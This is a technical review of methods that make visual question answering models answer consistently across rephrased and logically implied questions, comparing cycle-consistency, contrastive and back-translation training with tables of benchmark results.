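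Earlier question generators took a single answer as input. Shah and colleagues give the generator the VQA model's full list of answer probabilities, so it can learn from how confident the model is. A split between "red" and "brown" also shows that the question was about a color.

The VQA model has the same weights in steps 1 and 3, so anything it learns from the new wording also affects how it answers the original question. Shah and colleagues point out that this amounts to data augmentation, since the model sees several generated versions of a question.

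### The loss

Let $Q$ be the original question and $A$ its correct answer. $A'$ is the model's first answer, $Q'$ the generated question and $A''$ the answer to it. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_F(A,A')+\lambda_G\,L_G(Q,Q')+\lambda_C\,L_{\text{cycle}}(A,A''),$$

with $\lambda_G=1.0$ and $\lambda_C=0.5$.

$L_F$ is the ordinary VQA loss, a cross-entropy that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. In the door example it is $-\ln 0.7\approx 0.36$.

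$L_G$ trains the generator to reproduce the original question. At each position, the generator receives the correct words so far, and $L_G$ penalizes it for giving the correct next word a low probability.

$L_{\text{cycle}}$ is the same kind of cross-entropy as $L_F$, computed on the model's answer to the generated question. In the example it is $-\ln 0.4\approx 0.92$, which a weight of 0.5 reduces to 0.46. Even at half weight, the new wording affects this update more than the original does, because the model gave the correct answer a lower probability under the new wording.

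The cycle loss compares the second answer with the correct answer, not with the model's first answer. A model that wrongly answers "yellow" to both wordings is therefore penalized for both answers. If the loss only required the two answers to match, the model could reduce it by giving the same wrong answer to both.

Nothing in the loss rewards a new wording. $L_G$ is lowest when the generator copies the original question exactly, and the cycle would then train the VQA model on the same question twice. New wordings come from the noise and from the generator's failure to copy perfectly, and in practice there are few of them. When *Contrast and Classify* ran this generator with 88 different noise inputs per question and filtered the output, an average of 0.96 distinct rephrasings per question remained, compared with 2.89 from back-translation.

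### Keeping bad questions out

The cycle loss assumes that the generated question has the same correct answer as the original. If the generator writes a question with a different answer, the loss may train the VQA model to answer it incorrectly. Shah and colleagues added three safeguards against this and related failures.

The question generator receives an answer and image features weighted by the VQA model's attention when it answered the original question. The attention weights help because an answer carries much less information than a question. For one picture of a room with a bed, the generator wrote "Is the bed made?", "Is the wall white?" and "Does the desk look messy?", and the answer "yes" fits all three. "Yes" and the whole picture wouldn't be enough to determine which of these to rephrase. If the VQA model's attention was mostly on the bed, the new question is more likely to be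 about the bed. This helps less when several questions concern the same object. "Is the bed made?" and "Is the bed white in color?" would probably draw attention to the same region.

A gate filters the generated questions before they go back to the VQA model for training. It keeps a question if the VQA model answers it correctly, or if the question's encoding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the encoding of the original question. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

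| | VQA model gives the correct answer | VQA model gives another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.9 | Kept | Kept |
| Similarity of 0.9 or less | Kept | Dropped |

A question that the model already answers correctly usually produces a small loss, so it does little harm even if it isn't a true rephrasing. For example, "Is the wall white?" can pass as a version of "Is the bed made?" if the model answers "yes" to both. The largest corrections come from questions that are similar to the original but that the model answers incorrectly. The training is supposed to remove these answer flips.

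The gate probably also discards some useful rephrasings. If a model encodes a question and its rephrasing very differently and answers the rephrasing wrongly, the gate drops the rephrasing, even though the model most needs correcting in such cases. Shah and colleagues don't report how many questions the gate drops or how often people would agree with its decisions.

The cycle loss stays off for the first 5,500 training iterations, while the VQA model learns to answer ordinary questions and the generator learns to write them. Shah and colleagues were concerned that if the cycle began earlier, both networks could produce bad outputs that happened to satisfy the loss. For example, the generator might write the same garbled string whenever the answer is "yes", and the VQA model might learn to answer "yes" to that string. The cycle loss would then be low even though the VQA model had learned nothing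 about real questions.

### Earlier uses of the idea

Researchers had already used cycles in machine translation. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) translated a sentence into another language and back, and rewarded the two translation models when the original sentence was easy to recover. They added a small reward for fluency in the intermediate translation. This method let the models learn from untranslated text.

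A French-to-English model trained the ordinary way on a tenth of the usual 12 million sentence pairs scored 22.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Adding the cycle raised the score to 27.50, about the same as ordinary training on all the pairs (27.49). Xia and colleagues introduced the cycle gradually. They started with models already trained on translated pairs, filled half of each early batch with translated pairs, and slowly reduced that share to zero.

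Translation suits a cycle better than VQA does, because a sentence and its translation contain roughly the same information. For translation, Xia and colleagues also used reinforcement learning so that a poor reconstruction would change the model that wrote the middle sentence. Shah and colleagues describe no such step for their generator, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through the choice of a word. The generator therefore appears to learn mainly from copying original questions, while the cycle loss mainly trains the VQA model.

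The closest forerunner in VQA is iQAN, introduced in *Visual Question Generation as Dual Task of Visual Question Answering* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2017). It trains one network both to answer questions and to generate questions from answers, with most weights shared between the two tasks. Extra loss terms pull the network's predicted vector for a question towards the vector of the real question, and do the same for answers. iQAN's joint training does not feed a generated question back to be answered. Shah and colleagues added that step.

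Li and colleagues ran their main tests of iQAN only on questions starting with "what", "where" or "who", because they considered it nearly impossible to recover the intended question from an answer such as "yes". Joint training raised accuracy from 50.72% to 51.49% on those questions, but only from 54.83% to 54.97% on all of VQA v2.0. They attribute the smaller gain to the question-generation loss, which dominated training when the answers contained too little information about the questions. Shah and colleagues use attention to address this weakness, which lets them train on every type of question.

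### What each part does to ordinary accuracy

Shah and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured accuracy on test-dev, a standard portion of the VQA v2.0 test set. Test-dev contains ordinary questions rather than rephrasings.

| Training | BUTD | Pythia | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.25 | 68.43 | 69.64 |
| + question generator | 66.83 | 68.58 | 69.69 |
| + second answer, without the gate | 62.18 | 63.77 | 66.31 |
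| + gate | 67.55 | 68.88 | 69.87 |

Sending every generated question back to the VQA model cut BUTD's accuracy from 66.83% with ordinary training to 62.18%. Pythia lost 4.8 points and BAN lost 3.4. With the gate, all three models scored slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Wrong training answers probably caused the large drop. Suppose the original question is "Is the bus moving?", the answer is "no", and the generator writes "Is it daytime?" about a picture taken at noon. The cycle loss then trains the model to answer "no" to the generated question, which is wrong.

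Generated questions can help even without a filter. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model only 10% of the training questions, plus the answers alone for the other 90%. Generating questions for those answers, with no filter, raised accuracy from 33.60% to 37.83%. This was easier to achieve because extra data helps more when there is little of it, and because the experiment left out yes/no questions, for which the generator is most likely to write something different. Shah and colleagues started with all of the real questions, so generated questions could help less and bad ones could do more harm.

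The gains in the last row are small, from 0.23 points for BAN to 1.30 for BUTD. On the validation set, BAN gains the most (0.73), followed by BUTD (0.48) and Pythia (0.25). Shah and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of any single gain is due to chance. But all six gains are positive, so the method probably doesn't harm ordinary accuracy.

The evidence that learning to generate questions helps by itself is weaker. Shah and colleagues write that it slightly improved every model, but Pythia's validation accuracy fell from 65.78% to 65.39%, and BAN's test-dev gain was only 0.05 points.

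These experiments also leave out some useful comparisons. Shah and colleagues call all their design choices crucial, but they don't report a model trained with the cycle loss from the beginning, so the value of the late start is untested. They don't give consensus scores for each row of the table either. The gate clearly protects ordinary accuracy, but the results don't show how much each part contributes to robustness.

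Shah and colleagues found that adding a fourth loss lowered Pythia's validation accuracy by 1.34 points, to below that of ordinary training. This loss penalised differences between the model's attention for the original question and for the generated one, since it seems natural that a model should use the same part of the picture to answer two wordings of a question. They suspect that four different losses are hard to minimise together. Some generated questions may also have been about something else, in which case the model should have used a different part of the picture. They report only the effect on ordinary accuracy, so the extra loss might still have made answers more consistent.

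### How good are the generated questions?

Shah and colleagues compared their generator with iQAN and with the model from *iVQA* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2017), which also writes a question for a given image and answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this task tests image understanding better than VQA does, because an answer provides less information than a question. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that training a model to generate questions, as their method does, should make it rely less on shortcuts in the wording.

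The scores below measure how closely the generated questions match the original ones. BLEU-1 counts shared words, BLEU-4 also counts shared sequences of up to four words, and CIDEr gives more weight to rarer sequences.

| Generator | Questions tested | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iQAN | Restricted types | 0.582 | 0.320 | 2.222 |
| Pythia with cycle training | Restricted types | 0.708 | 0.339 | 2.301 |
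| iVQA | All | 0.430 | 0.208 | 1.714 |
| Pythia with cycle training | All | 0.486 | 0.226 | 1.843 |

The cycle-trained generator scored highest on these and on the other four measures that Shah and colleagues used. However, it may have had an advantage over iVQA, because in its normal setup it receives image features that the VQA model selected after reading the original question, and these hint at what the question was.

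These measures are also poorly suited to rephrasing. "What is the color of the door?" is a perfect rephrasing of "What color is the door?", but it scores low on BLEU-4 because the two have no four-word sequence in common. An exact copy of the original would get the highest score but wouldn't help make the model more robust. The scores are good evidence that the generator stays close to the original question, but they don't show that it produces varied wordings, and the low count in *Contrast and Classify* suggests that it doesn't.

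### Can the models tell when they are wrong?

A model that is less confident in its wrong answers is easier to use safely, because a system can decline to answer when confidence is low. Shah and colleagues tested whether cycle training helps with this, using two methods to predict whether an answer is correct. One checks whether the model's confidence is above a threshold. The other is a small classifier that takes the image, the predicted answer and the VQA model's encoding of the question. They trained the classifier separately and left the VQA model unchanged.

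The table gives F1 scores, which here combine precision and recall in the same way as SQuAD's F1.

| Model | Confidence threshold | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| BUTD with cycle training | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Pythia | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Pythia with cycle training | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Cycle training raised F1 scores by 0.01 or 0.02. One of these gains may be larger, since the precision and recall listed for cycle-trained Pythia with a threshold (0.77 and 0.81) give an F1 of 0.79 rather than the listed 0.77. The separate classifier still helped more, adding 0.05 to BUTD's score and 0.06 to Pythia's without any change to the VQA model.

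Shah and colleagues conclude that cycle training makes models better calibrated and aware of their failures, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and F1 at one threshold doesn't measure this. The baseline is also unclear, because Shah and colleagues don't specify whether F1 measures how well a method identifies correct answers or wrong ones. In the first case, labelling every answer "correct" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.65 for BUTD, giving an F1 of 0.79, which is higher than any of the published threshold scores. In the second case, the published scores would be much more impressive.

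### More questions right in every wording

The main test of the method is VQA-Rephrasings. Shah and colleagues again kept this dataset out of training, so any improvement had to carry over from machine-written questions to human-written ones. They report results for three of their four models, leaving out MUTAN.

| Model | Training | Originals | Rephrasings | CS(1) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
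| BUTD | Ordinary | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 34.47 |
| BUTD | Cycle | 62.44 | 52.58 | 61.66 | 42.55 |
| Pythia | Ordinary | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 39.49 |
| Pythia | Cycle | 64.52 | 55.65 | 64.36 | 44.30 |
| BAN | Ordinary | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 39.87 |
| BAN | Cycle | 65.87 | 56.59 | 65.77 | 48.18 |

With cycle training, CS(4) rose by 8.08 points for BUTD, 4.81 for Pythia and 8.31 for BAN. For BAN, that means it answered about 3,400 more questions correctly in every wording. On the question where ordinary Pythia had twice answered "blue", cycle-trained Pythia correctly answered "yellow" to all four wordings. Cycle training didn't give the model abilities it lacked. Pythia has no component for counting, and both versions got both wordings wrong on a question whose answer was 4.

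Accuracy on the rephrasings rose much less, by 1.36 points for BUTD, 1.45 for Pythia and 0.72 for BAN. The accuracy gap between original questions and rephrasings also changed little. It shrank from 10.3 to 9.9 points for BUTD and from 9.9 to 8.9 for Pythia. For BAN it grew slightly, from 9.1 to 9.3, so judged by this gap alone, cycle training had almost no effect on BAN.

Both results can be true if the models gave nearly the same number of correct answers but spread them differently across questions. The next table shows the calculation for BAN, per 100 questions with four wordings each, using the consensus score's lenient definition of a correct answer.

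| Per 100 questions | Ordinary | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 400 | 259.5 | 263.1 |
| Questions right in all four wordings | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers to those questions | 159.5 | 192.7 |
| Correct answers to the other questions | 100.0 | 70.4 |

After cycle training, BAN gave 3.6 more correct answers per 100 questions, but it answered 8.3 more questions per 100 correctly in every wording. Each question that became right in every wording needed at least one new correct answer, so BAN must have lost at least 4.7 correct answers per 100 questions elsewhere. The same calculation gives minimum losses of 3.6 for BUTD and 1.1 for Pythia.

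So the models became reliable on some questions and worse on others that they had previously got right in at least one wording. BAN became more like the steady model in the earlier ten-question example. Before cycle training, 39% of its correct answers were to questions it got wrong in some other wording, and afterwards 27% were. The share fell from 43% to 31% for BUTD and from 38% to 31% for Pythia.

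With cycle-consistency training, someone who asks a question once, in their own words, is only about 1 point more likely to get a correct answer. The benefit is greater for someone who needs a system to behave the same way for different users. The lowest rate of answer flips consistent with BAN's scores fell from 33% of questions to 23%. Shah and colleagues don't publish flip rates, and these figures are only minimums, so the actual rate may have fallen by a different amount.

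### How far to trust the consensus gains

The published consensus scores for cycle-trained Pythia, like those for ordinary Pythia and BAN, break the rule that links CS(2), CS(3) and CS(4). Given its other scores, cycle-trained Pythia's CS(2) would have to be at least 57.5%, but the published figure is 55.45%. If CS(4) is the only wrong score for ordinary BAN, its true value is at least 41.8%, and cycle training raises BAN's CS(4) by at most 6.4 points instead of 8.3.

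BUTD's scores fit the rule both before and after cycle-consistency training, but the change between them is hard to believe. It implies that the share of questions with exactly two correct wordings rose from 2% to 24%, while the share with exactly one fell from 27% to 3%. It is more certain that consistency improved than by how much, since CS(2), CS(3) and CS(4) all rose by at least 3 points for every model.

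The reported results for the test of attention are also inconsistent. Shah and colleagues trained a version of Pythia whose generator received ordinary image features, without the VQA model's attention. They write that this version gained 3.58 points in CS(4), compared with 8.08 for the version with attention. But their table lists a gain of 4.81 points for Pythia and 8.08 for BUTD.

The mix-up leaves attention's contribution unclear. If the experiment used BUTD and the text names the wrong model, attention added 4.5 points. If it used Pythia and only the 8.08 is wrong, attention added about 1.2 points, and the method works nearly as well without it.

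## Was the cycle needed, or did other training do as well?

Other training methods scored higher than the cycle, but mostly on better models. A transformer trained with no added questions answered 51.8% of the VQA-Rephrasings questions correctly in all four wordings, a measure called CS(4), compared with 48.2% for BAN with cycle training, the best of Shah and colleagues' models. The cycle still has the largest published gain in CS(4) on a fixed model, though the baselines used to measure that gain were probably too low.

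### The case for the cycle

Shah and colleagues considered paying people to rephrase the training questions, but judged that this would not always scale. VQA v2.0 has about 444,000 training questions, so three rephrasings of each would come to 1.3 million, eleven times as many as people wrote for VQA-Rephrasings. The cycle needs no new annotation, because the generator learns from questions and answers already in the dataset. It also improved three models with different designs, BUTD, Pythia and BAN.

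Back-translation has both of these advantages too. It needs translation models, but anyone can download those, and it produces all the rephrasings before training starts. The VQA model then trains without a second network, a gate or a delayed loss. So the cycle is worth the added complexity only if it makes models more robust than back-translation does.

### Pulling rephrasings together

The most useful comparison comes from *Contrast and Classify*, in which Kant, Moudgil and colleagues tried both sources of rephrasings on one model. They also objected that ordinary training treats a question and its rephrasing as unrelated examples, so the model never learns that they belong together. Their method, ConClaT, adds a contrastive loss that makes the connection explicit.

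The VQA model combines the image and the question into one vector just before it chooses an answer. A small extra network turns this into a shorter vector $z$. For an example $i$ and another example $p$ with the same correct answer, the loss is

$$\ell_{ip}=-\log\frac{\exp(\Phi(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\Phi(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\Phi$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all the other examples in the batch. The loss is small when $z_i$ is much closer to $z_p$ than to the rest.

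The picture of the red door and the blue suitcase can illustrate the loss, using invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1. "What color is the door?" has a similarity of 0.8 with its rephrasing and 0.7 with "What color is the suitcase?". If there are no other examples, the loss is $-\ln\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^7}\approx 0.31$. If training lowers the similarity with the suitcase question to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007.

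The loss also pulls together unrelated questions that share an answer, such as "Is the dog atop a sofa?" and "Is there broccoli in the picture?". It acts only on the last vector before the answer, so the model can still process the two questions differently in earlier layers. Kant and colleagues give rephrasings 20 times the weight of other examples with the same answer, because a batch often contains several such examples but only one rephrasing.

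Half of the examples that the model learns to push away are random. A quarter show the same image with a question that has a different answer, and a quarter pair a similar question with another image. In one such pair, the answer to a question about what is in the oven is "pot" for one image and "turkey" for the other. So a model can't reduce the loss by ignoring the image, or by treating all questions about an image as the same. One update in four uses the contrastive loss, and the other three use the ordinary answer loss.

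Kant and colleagues rephrased each question by running it through 88 pairs of translation models, which produced 27 distinct versions on average. They dropped versions whose similarity to the original was below 0.95 and kept up to three of the rest. Some bad rephrasings still passed the filter, such as "What is the meaning of the oven?" for "What is in the oven?".

### What the generated questions added

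The transformer is modelled on UNITER, an early vision-language model, and encodes the question with a small BERT. The table compares it with Shah and colleagues' best model. VQA accuracy is measured on the whole VQA v2.0 validation set.

| Model and training | CS(3) | CS(4) | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN, cycle | 51.76 | 48.18 | 66.77 |
| Transformer, no added questions | 55.10 | 51.82 | 66.46 |
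| + questions from Shah's generator | 54.92 | 51.85 | 64.50 |
| + those questions and contrastive loss | 55.33 | 52.31 | 64.74 |
| + back-translated questions | 55.53 | 52.36 | 66.31 |
| + those questions and contrastive loss | 57.08 | 53.99 | 66.98 |

Without any added questions, the transformer beat cycle-trained BAN by 3.6 points on CS(4). Its VQA accuracy was 0.3 points lower, so being a better VQA model in general doesn't explain its advantage on rephrasings. A likely reason is its BERT encoder, which was pretrained on text with far more varied wording than VQA's training questions.

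Le (2021) reports a similar result in *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning*. BUTD with BERT as its question encoder scored 45.4 on CS(4), compared with 42.5 for BUTD with cycle training, though its accuracy on the rephrasings was slightly lower (52.1% compared with 52.6%). It beat cycle training on CS(4) only when it averaged BERT's outputs for all the words. With BERT's single summary vector, it scored 36.9.

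Adding the generator's questions raised the transformer's CS(4) by 0.03 points, or about 12 questions out of 40,504, and cut VQA accuracy by almost 2 points. This is evidence against the generator, but it doesn't test the full cycle. In the full cycle, the questions change as the VQA model learns, and the model may also benefit from learning to generate them. Neither could happen in the transformer experiment, because Kant and colleagues generated the questions in advance and used them as fixed training data.

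The comparison with back-translation isn't quite even either, because the generator supplied only a third as many usable rephrasings. Kant and colleagues also found the generator's questions lower in quality, and had to reduce the similarity threshold to 0.85 to keep even that many. The experiment can't separate the effects of number and quality.

Back-translation alone did little more, raising CS(4) by 0.54 points and slightly lowering VQA accuracy. Adding the contrastive loss raised CS(4) by another 1.63 points with the same questions, so this model gained more from the way training used the rephrasings than from the rephrasings alone.

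The extra weight on rephrasings accounts for only 0.63 points of that 1.63-point gain, since CS(4) was still 53.36 when Kant and colleagues gave rephrasings the same weight as any other example with the same answer. The training schedule mattered more. Training with the contrastive loss first and the answer loss afterwards gave a CS(4) of 49.20, lower than with no contrastive loss.

### Training on other kinds of rewording

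Two other methods also train on reworded questions, but both probably perform much worse on questions written by people than on their own test questions.

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, rephrased questions with the same kind of back-translation and similarity score as Ribeiro and colleagues, and kept the closest version. They also made small changes to the image features, chosen to push the model towards a wrong answer. They call both kinds of example adversarial, but the rephrasings are ordinary close rewordings with small edits and weren't chosen to fool the model.

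When BUTD was trained on the altered examples alongside the originals, its flip rate on validation questions rephrased by the same method fell from 36.7% to 18.8%, and its accuracy on them rose from 54.03% to 63.18%. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 63.32% to 65.16%, so the accuracy gap between original and rephrased questions shrank from 9.3 points to 2.0.

No cycle-trained model closed the gap like that, but Tang and colleagues didn't use VQA-Rephrasings. Their model had trained on output from the same translation system that generated the test, and it may have learned patterns specific to that system. Also, four people judged a sample of 100 rephrasings and on average accepted only 84% as similar in meaning. If the other 16% do differ in meaning, a perfect model might change its answer on many of them, and a flip rate much below 18.8% could even be a bad sign.

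Tang and colleagues also compared their VQA accuracy with the cycle's. Their BUTD model reached 67.78% on test-dev, and Shah and colleagues' reached 67.55%. Shah and colleagues started with a stronger version of BUTD, so the cycle added 1.30 points, compared with 2.55 for Tang and colleagues' method. Some of that larger gain comes from the altered images. On the validation set, rephrased questions alone accounted for 1.37 of the 1.84 points gained.

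One of their side experiments is relevant to the late start that Shah and colleagues used but never tested. Adding the altered examples from epoch 5 until training ended at epoch 25 gave 63.93%, while adding them only between epochs 10 and 15 gave 65.16%. The method is different, but the result suggests that when such examples are added can matter as much as the examples themselves.

Whitehead and colleagues edited questions by rule, using word lists. Some rules swap synonyms ("car" and "automobile"), some swap short phrases, and some swap opposites ("open" and "closed"), which reverses the answer. They used modular networks, which answer in steps and combine several small modules at each step, such as one that finds an object and one that describes it. If $w_t$ holds the weights on the modules at step $t$ for the original question, and $\tilde w_t$ the weights for the edited one, training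 adds the penalty

$$L_m=\lambda\sum_t d(w_t,\tilde w_t),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two sets of weights. "Which country's flag is displayed behind the TV?" and "Which country's flag appears behind the TV?" should need the same steps, so the network pays for using different ones. The penalty works for opposites as well, because a model has to find the window and check its state whether the question says "open" or "closed".

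This training raised the consensus score of a network called XNM from 68.8 to 74.4 on Whitehead and colleagues' own test set. On VQA-Rephrasings, the consensus score rose by only 0.4 points and accuracy on the rephrasings by 0.7. Their test set uses the same substitution rules as the training, and the biggest gain there was on opposites (76.0 to 84.7), which aren't rephrasings. The gain was 5.3 points on synonyms and 1.1 on phrases. People who rephrase a question rarely just replace one word with a synonym, so this training covers only a small part of what they do.

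### Training on missing words and on attention

In *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained models to notice the words that matter. Training on rephrasings could weaken this ability. Their program finds the word that contributes most to the correct answer and hides it. For example, it hides "tie" in "What color is the man's tie?", and the model learns that "green" is no longer a correct answer. The program does the same with images, by hiding the tie.

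Chen and colleagues applied this to LMH, a version of BUTD designed to rely less on answers that are common for a type of question. CS(4) rose from 29.11 to 31.17. They divided VQA-Rephrasings differently, following a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test, so these scores are much lower than the others and can't be compared with the cycle's. On that benchmark, accuracy rose from 52.45% to 58.95%, but on ordinary VQA v2.0 it fell by 1.7 points.

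Le's method, GAP, leaves the questions alone and trains the model's attention. A parser picks out the noun phrases in a question, and a separate network, already trained to match phrases to parts of a picture, finds the region each phrase describes. This gives a target for how much attention each word ($\gamma^*$) and each region ($\beta^*$) should get. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{VQA}}+\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma^*\,\|\,\gamma)+\lambda_v\,\mathrm{KL}(\beta^*\,\|\,\beta),$$

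where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the model's actual attention weights, and each KL term is zero when they match the target. Two wordings that mention the same objects get similar targets for the image, so attention should move less when the wording changes.

The later paper on GAP, *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2022), drops the separately trained matching network. This version learns the matches from paired questions and images, and can also adjust attention when the model answers a new question.

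In Le's thesis, BUTD with GAP has a CS(4) of 47.9, over 5 points above BUTD with the cycle. But Le also extracted new image features and used a different question encoder. Without GAP, Le's BUTD already scored 54.7% on the rephrasings, 2 points more than Shah and colleagues' BUTD after cycle training. GAP raised that to 55.7%, so most of the lead in accuracy over the cycle came from Le's baseline. GAP raised the accuracy of two other models by 0.7 and 0.6 points.

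### What the cycle probably adds

Studies compare each method fairly with its own base model, but hardly ever with other methods. Only Kant and colleagues tried two sources of rephrasings on one model. The gains within each model can still be compared roughly, if the comparison allows for CS(4) tending to rise whenever a model becomes more accurate. The last column of the table estimates that effect by assuming that CS(4) stays the same fraction of CS(1).

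| Method and base model | Gain in CS(1) | Gain in CS(4) | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, BUTD | 1.11 | 8.08 | 0.6 |
| Cycle, Pythia | 0.93 | 4.81 | 0.6 |
| Cycle, BAN | 0.89 | 8.31 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive loss, transformer | 1.04 | 1.63 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual samples, LMH | 3.36 | 2.06 | 1.9 |

The counterfactual samples made LMH more accurate but hardly more consistent. The contrastive loss improved both accuracy and consistency somewhat. The cycle's gains were nearly all in consistency, which it improved much more than any other method in the table did.

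Besides the inconsistencies in Shah and colleagues' published consensus scores, their baseline, an ordinary BUTD, seems weak. Jolly and Kapoor's plain BUTD and Le's both did better on the rephrasings than Shah and colleagues' did after cycle training. Almost any extra training can easily improve a weak baseline. Le doesn't give consensus scores for the plain rerun, which would have shown how much of the 8-point gain in CS(4) remains against a better baseline.

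A stronger model also has less room to improve. The transformer started with a CS(4) of 51.8, and a gain of 1.6 points from there may be harder to get than a larger gain from 34.5. The table therefore doesn't show that the cycle is five times as good as the contrastive loss.

The cycle probably made the 2019 models more consistent, but nobody has established by how much. It wasn't needed to reach their scores, since a model with a BERT question encoder reached them without it. It's still unclear whether the cycle would improve a model that already has a BERT encoder. Training Kant and colleagues' transformer with the full cycle, in a few separate runs, would answer that.

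### Question-and-answer cycles since 2025

Newer work has kept the idea of checking questions and answers against each other, but mostly uses it to produce training data. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. They first trained the model to write a question and answer for an image, and to recover either one from the other. It then wrote its own questions and answers for unlabelled images. For each pair, the model had to regenerate the answer from the question and the question from the answer, which gives the score

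$$S=\sqrt{\mathrm{Sim}(Q,Q')\times\mathrm{Sim}(A,A')},$$

where $Q'$ and $A'$ are the regenerated versions and Sim measures similarity. Deng and colleagues kept the top 20% and retrained the model on 200,000 of its own examples plus the original 665,000.

LLaVA often answers in whole sentences, such as one that begins "Yes, the man in the image appears to be in a band". These answers reveal much more of the question than a bare "yes", which the 2019 generator handled poorly.

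Accuracy on VQA v2.0 rose from 78.5% to 79.6% for the smaller LLaVA and from 80.0% to 81.3% for the larger one. Much of the gain may come from extra training on more images, since the smaller model reached 79.2% when retrained on a million of its own captions without the cycle. The eight main benchmarks don't compare answers to different wordings of the same question, so these gains are weak evidence about answer flips.

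Two projects are further from the original purpose. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) describes a model that, over several rounds, writes questions about unlabelled images, makes them harder, filters them and retrains on the result. The aim is to ask better questions without getting worse at answering them. *CycleCap* (2026) uses cycle consistency to improve image captions, and finds that scores on general vision-language benchmarks stay about level.

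*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) is the closest to what Shah and colleagues wanted. In its method, ConVLM, one model writes pairs of logically equivalent questions about an image, with answers. A second model then trains by reinforcement learning, with one reward for consistency and another for accuracy. The accuracy reward serves the same purpose as the correct answer in Shah and colleagues' cycle loss, but it relies on the first model's answers instead of human ones. If those answers are wrong, the second model is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

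## Do models accept what their own correct answers imply?

A model that gives the same answer to every rephrasing of a question can still contradict that answer when asked a different question. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) tested for such contradictions in *Are Red Roses Red?* with a program that turns a question and its correct answer into an implied question. For example, "What color is the rose? Red" becomes "Is the rose red?" Models that had answered the original question correctly got only 71–75% of the implied questions right. On one kind of question about numbers, VQA models did worse than guessing.

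### Implied questions about images

Ribeiro and colleagues write an implication as $(q,a)\rightarrow(q',a')$, meaning that if $a$ is the right answer to question $q$, then $a'$ must be the right answer to $q'$ about the same image or passage. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) makes this more precise by treating each question-answer pair as a statement, so that "Is it winter? Yes" becomes "It is winter". A model is inconsistent if it accepts one statement but rejects another that the first implies. It can consistently reject the first and accept the second, for example by denying that there is exactly one bird but accepting that there are some birds.

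The VQA rules produce three types of yes/no question. The table shows the questions they produce from "How many birds? 1" and the answers given by Count, a VQA model with a counting module. Count had answered the original question correctly.

| Type | Implied question | Correct answer | Count's answer | Share of VQA questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Is there 1 bird? | yes | no | 56.8% |
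| Necessary | Are there any birds? | yes | no | 50.2% |
| Mutually exclusive | Are there 2 birds? | no | yes | 34.6% |

Taken together, Count's four answers mean that the picture contains one bird, two birds and no birds.

To write an equivalent question, the program uses a grammatical parser to combine the question and answer into a statement, then turns it into a yes/no question. "Who painted the wall? Man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall?" The program uses simpler rules to write necessary questions. After a "how many" question, it asks whether there are any of those objects, and after a noun answer, it asks whether that thing is in the picture.

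For a mutually exclusive question, the program needs a wrong answer of the same kind as the correct one. If the correct answer is a number, the program adds one. Otherwise, it looks in WordNet, a database of word meanings, for an opposite or another member of the same category. For example, "What room is this? Bathroom" leads to "Is this a kitchen?" Adding one is safer than subtracting one, because someone who sees three birds could reasonably answer "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?"

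For 67.3% of VQA questions, at least one rule works. Some of the questions produced are odd. For example, when the answer to a question about the top of a clock tower was "cross", the program produced "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?" as the mutually exclusive question.

### Implied questions about passages

A SQuAD model has to select its answer from the passage, so yes/no questions don't suit it. The program instead asks about a different part of the same fact. For "When did Zhenjin die? 1285", it works like this:

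1. It turns the question and answer into the statement "Zhenjin died in 1285." This means dropping "when", changing "did die" to "died" and putting "in" before the year.
2. A parser finds the parts of the statement, including the subject, "Zhenjin".
3. The program removes the subject and chooses a question word to replace it. Software that labels names and dates helps it choose "who" for a person.
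4. The new question is "Who died in 1285?", and its answer is "Zhenjin".

According to the passage, Kublai named his eldest son, Zhenjin, Crown Prince, "but he died before Kublai in 1285". A version of BiDAF correctly answered "1285" to the original question, but answered "Kublai" to the implied one. "Kublai" comes right before "in 1285" in the passage, so the mistake looks like the word-matching shortcut that Jia and Liang studied, although one example isn't enough to establish that.

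The program can ask about four parts of a statement:

| Part removed | Original question and answer | Implied question and answer | Share of SQuAD questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | When did Zhenjin die? 1285 | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin | 29.3% |
| Direct object | When did Denmark join the EU? 1972 | What did Denmark join in 1972? the EU | 10.0% |
| Adjective | When did the Chinese famine begin? 1331 | Which famine began in 1331? Chinese | 29.7% |
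| Prepositional phrase | Who received a bid in 1915? Edison | When did Edison receive a bid? 1915 | 46.1% |

Together, these rules cover 73.2% of SQuAD questions.

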